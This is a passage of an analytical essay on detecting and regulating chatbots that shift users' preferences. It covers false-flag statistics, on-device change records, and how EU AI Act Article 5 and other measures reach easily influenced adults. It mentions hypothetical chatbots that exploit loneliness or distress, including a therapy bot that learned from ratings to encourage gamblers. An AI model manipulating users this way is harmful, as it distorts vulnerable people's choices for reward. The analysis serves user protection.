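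The main difficulty is that people change for many reasons. Suppose an unaffected user's score varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the system flags any rise of 12 points or more. Among a million users, of whom 20,000 really shift by 12 points, it would correctly flag about 10,000 and wrongly flag about 65,000. If it checked every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag more than half of the unaffected users at least once a year. Teenagers would probably be wrongly flagged more often, since their tastes change quickly anyway.

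The system could separate its own influence from other influences by pausing its recommendations in randomly chosen weeks, but this method measures lasting changes poorly, and those matter most. Comparing changes in users' preferences with a forecast of "safe" shifts avoids the pauses, but it relies on a model of preference dynamics that nobody has shown to be accurate for individuals over long periods.

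A record of how much each person has changed also shows who is easy to change, so it raises the identification dilemma again. Keeping the record on the user's device, where only the user sees it, seems the best compromise. The user could then say whether the change was welcome. Someone who became a vegetarian after talking to a chatbot may be glad of it, and would resent a program that tried to reverse it. Asking users respects their choices, but their answers are not always reliable, because a system that has changed what they want may also have changed whether they approve.

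### Adults with no visible marker

The hardest person to protect is a very easily influenced adult of ordinary age, health and income. The table shows how current measures apply to such a person.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Does it reach this adult? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Minors on online platforms | No |
| SB 243 | Every user of a companion chatbot for some duties, known minors for others | Only through the notice that the chatbot isn't human and the suicide procedure |
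| SB 1119's protections for minors | Minors, or everyone if the operator doesn't determine ages | Only if the operator protects everyone |
| OpenAI's age prediction | Users who seem to be under 18 | Only by mistake |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Anyone, if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes, if significant harm is likely |

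The last two rows describe bans. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act prohibits systems that exploit the vulnerabilities it lists and materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the article has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the official guidance on it is not binding.

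That guidance, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, interprets the list of vulnerabilities fairly strictly. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as a specific social or economic situation, so the ban might protect Jo. Loneliness does not count, because anybody can be lonely. The ban also would not cover Hana, who believes what chatbots tell her, or Ivan, who talks to one every evening. It probably would not cover many of the anxious customers in the scenarios of Jiang and colleagues, although exploiting distress influenced them in much the same way as exploiting money worries.

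Article 5(1)(a) has no such list, and according to the guidelines it may cover exploiting loneliness. Neither ban requires the company to have intended the effect. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits individual weaknesses and leads certain users into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. If the company wanted to make people healthier but did not take suitable precautions, the ban can still apply. A therapy chatbot that had learned from ratings to encourage gamblers looks like a similar case.

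Neither ban protects preferences as such. Each applies only if the system distorts behaviour and the harm is significant, whether physical, psychological or financial. A chatbot that gave someone a lasting passion for betting might be illegal if heavy losses were likely. One that made the same person lose interest in an old friend would probably be legal unless this led to serious psychological harm.

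A regulator does not have to identify the people at risk. The guidelines require a plausible causal link and harm that is reasonably likely, and they allow scientific evidence about a system's effects. A randomised experiment could provide some of that evidence. If the lower bound on the fraction of people negatively affected is clearly above zero, the company can change the system for everyone without identifying them. If the experiment reported only an average effect near zero, the regulator would have no basis for acting on it.
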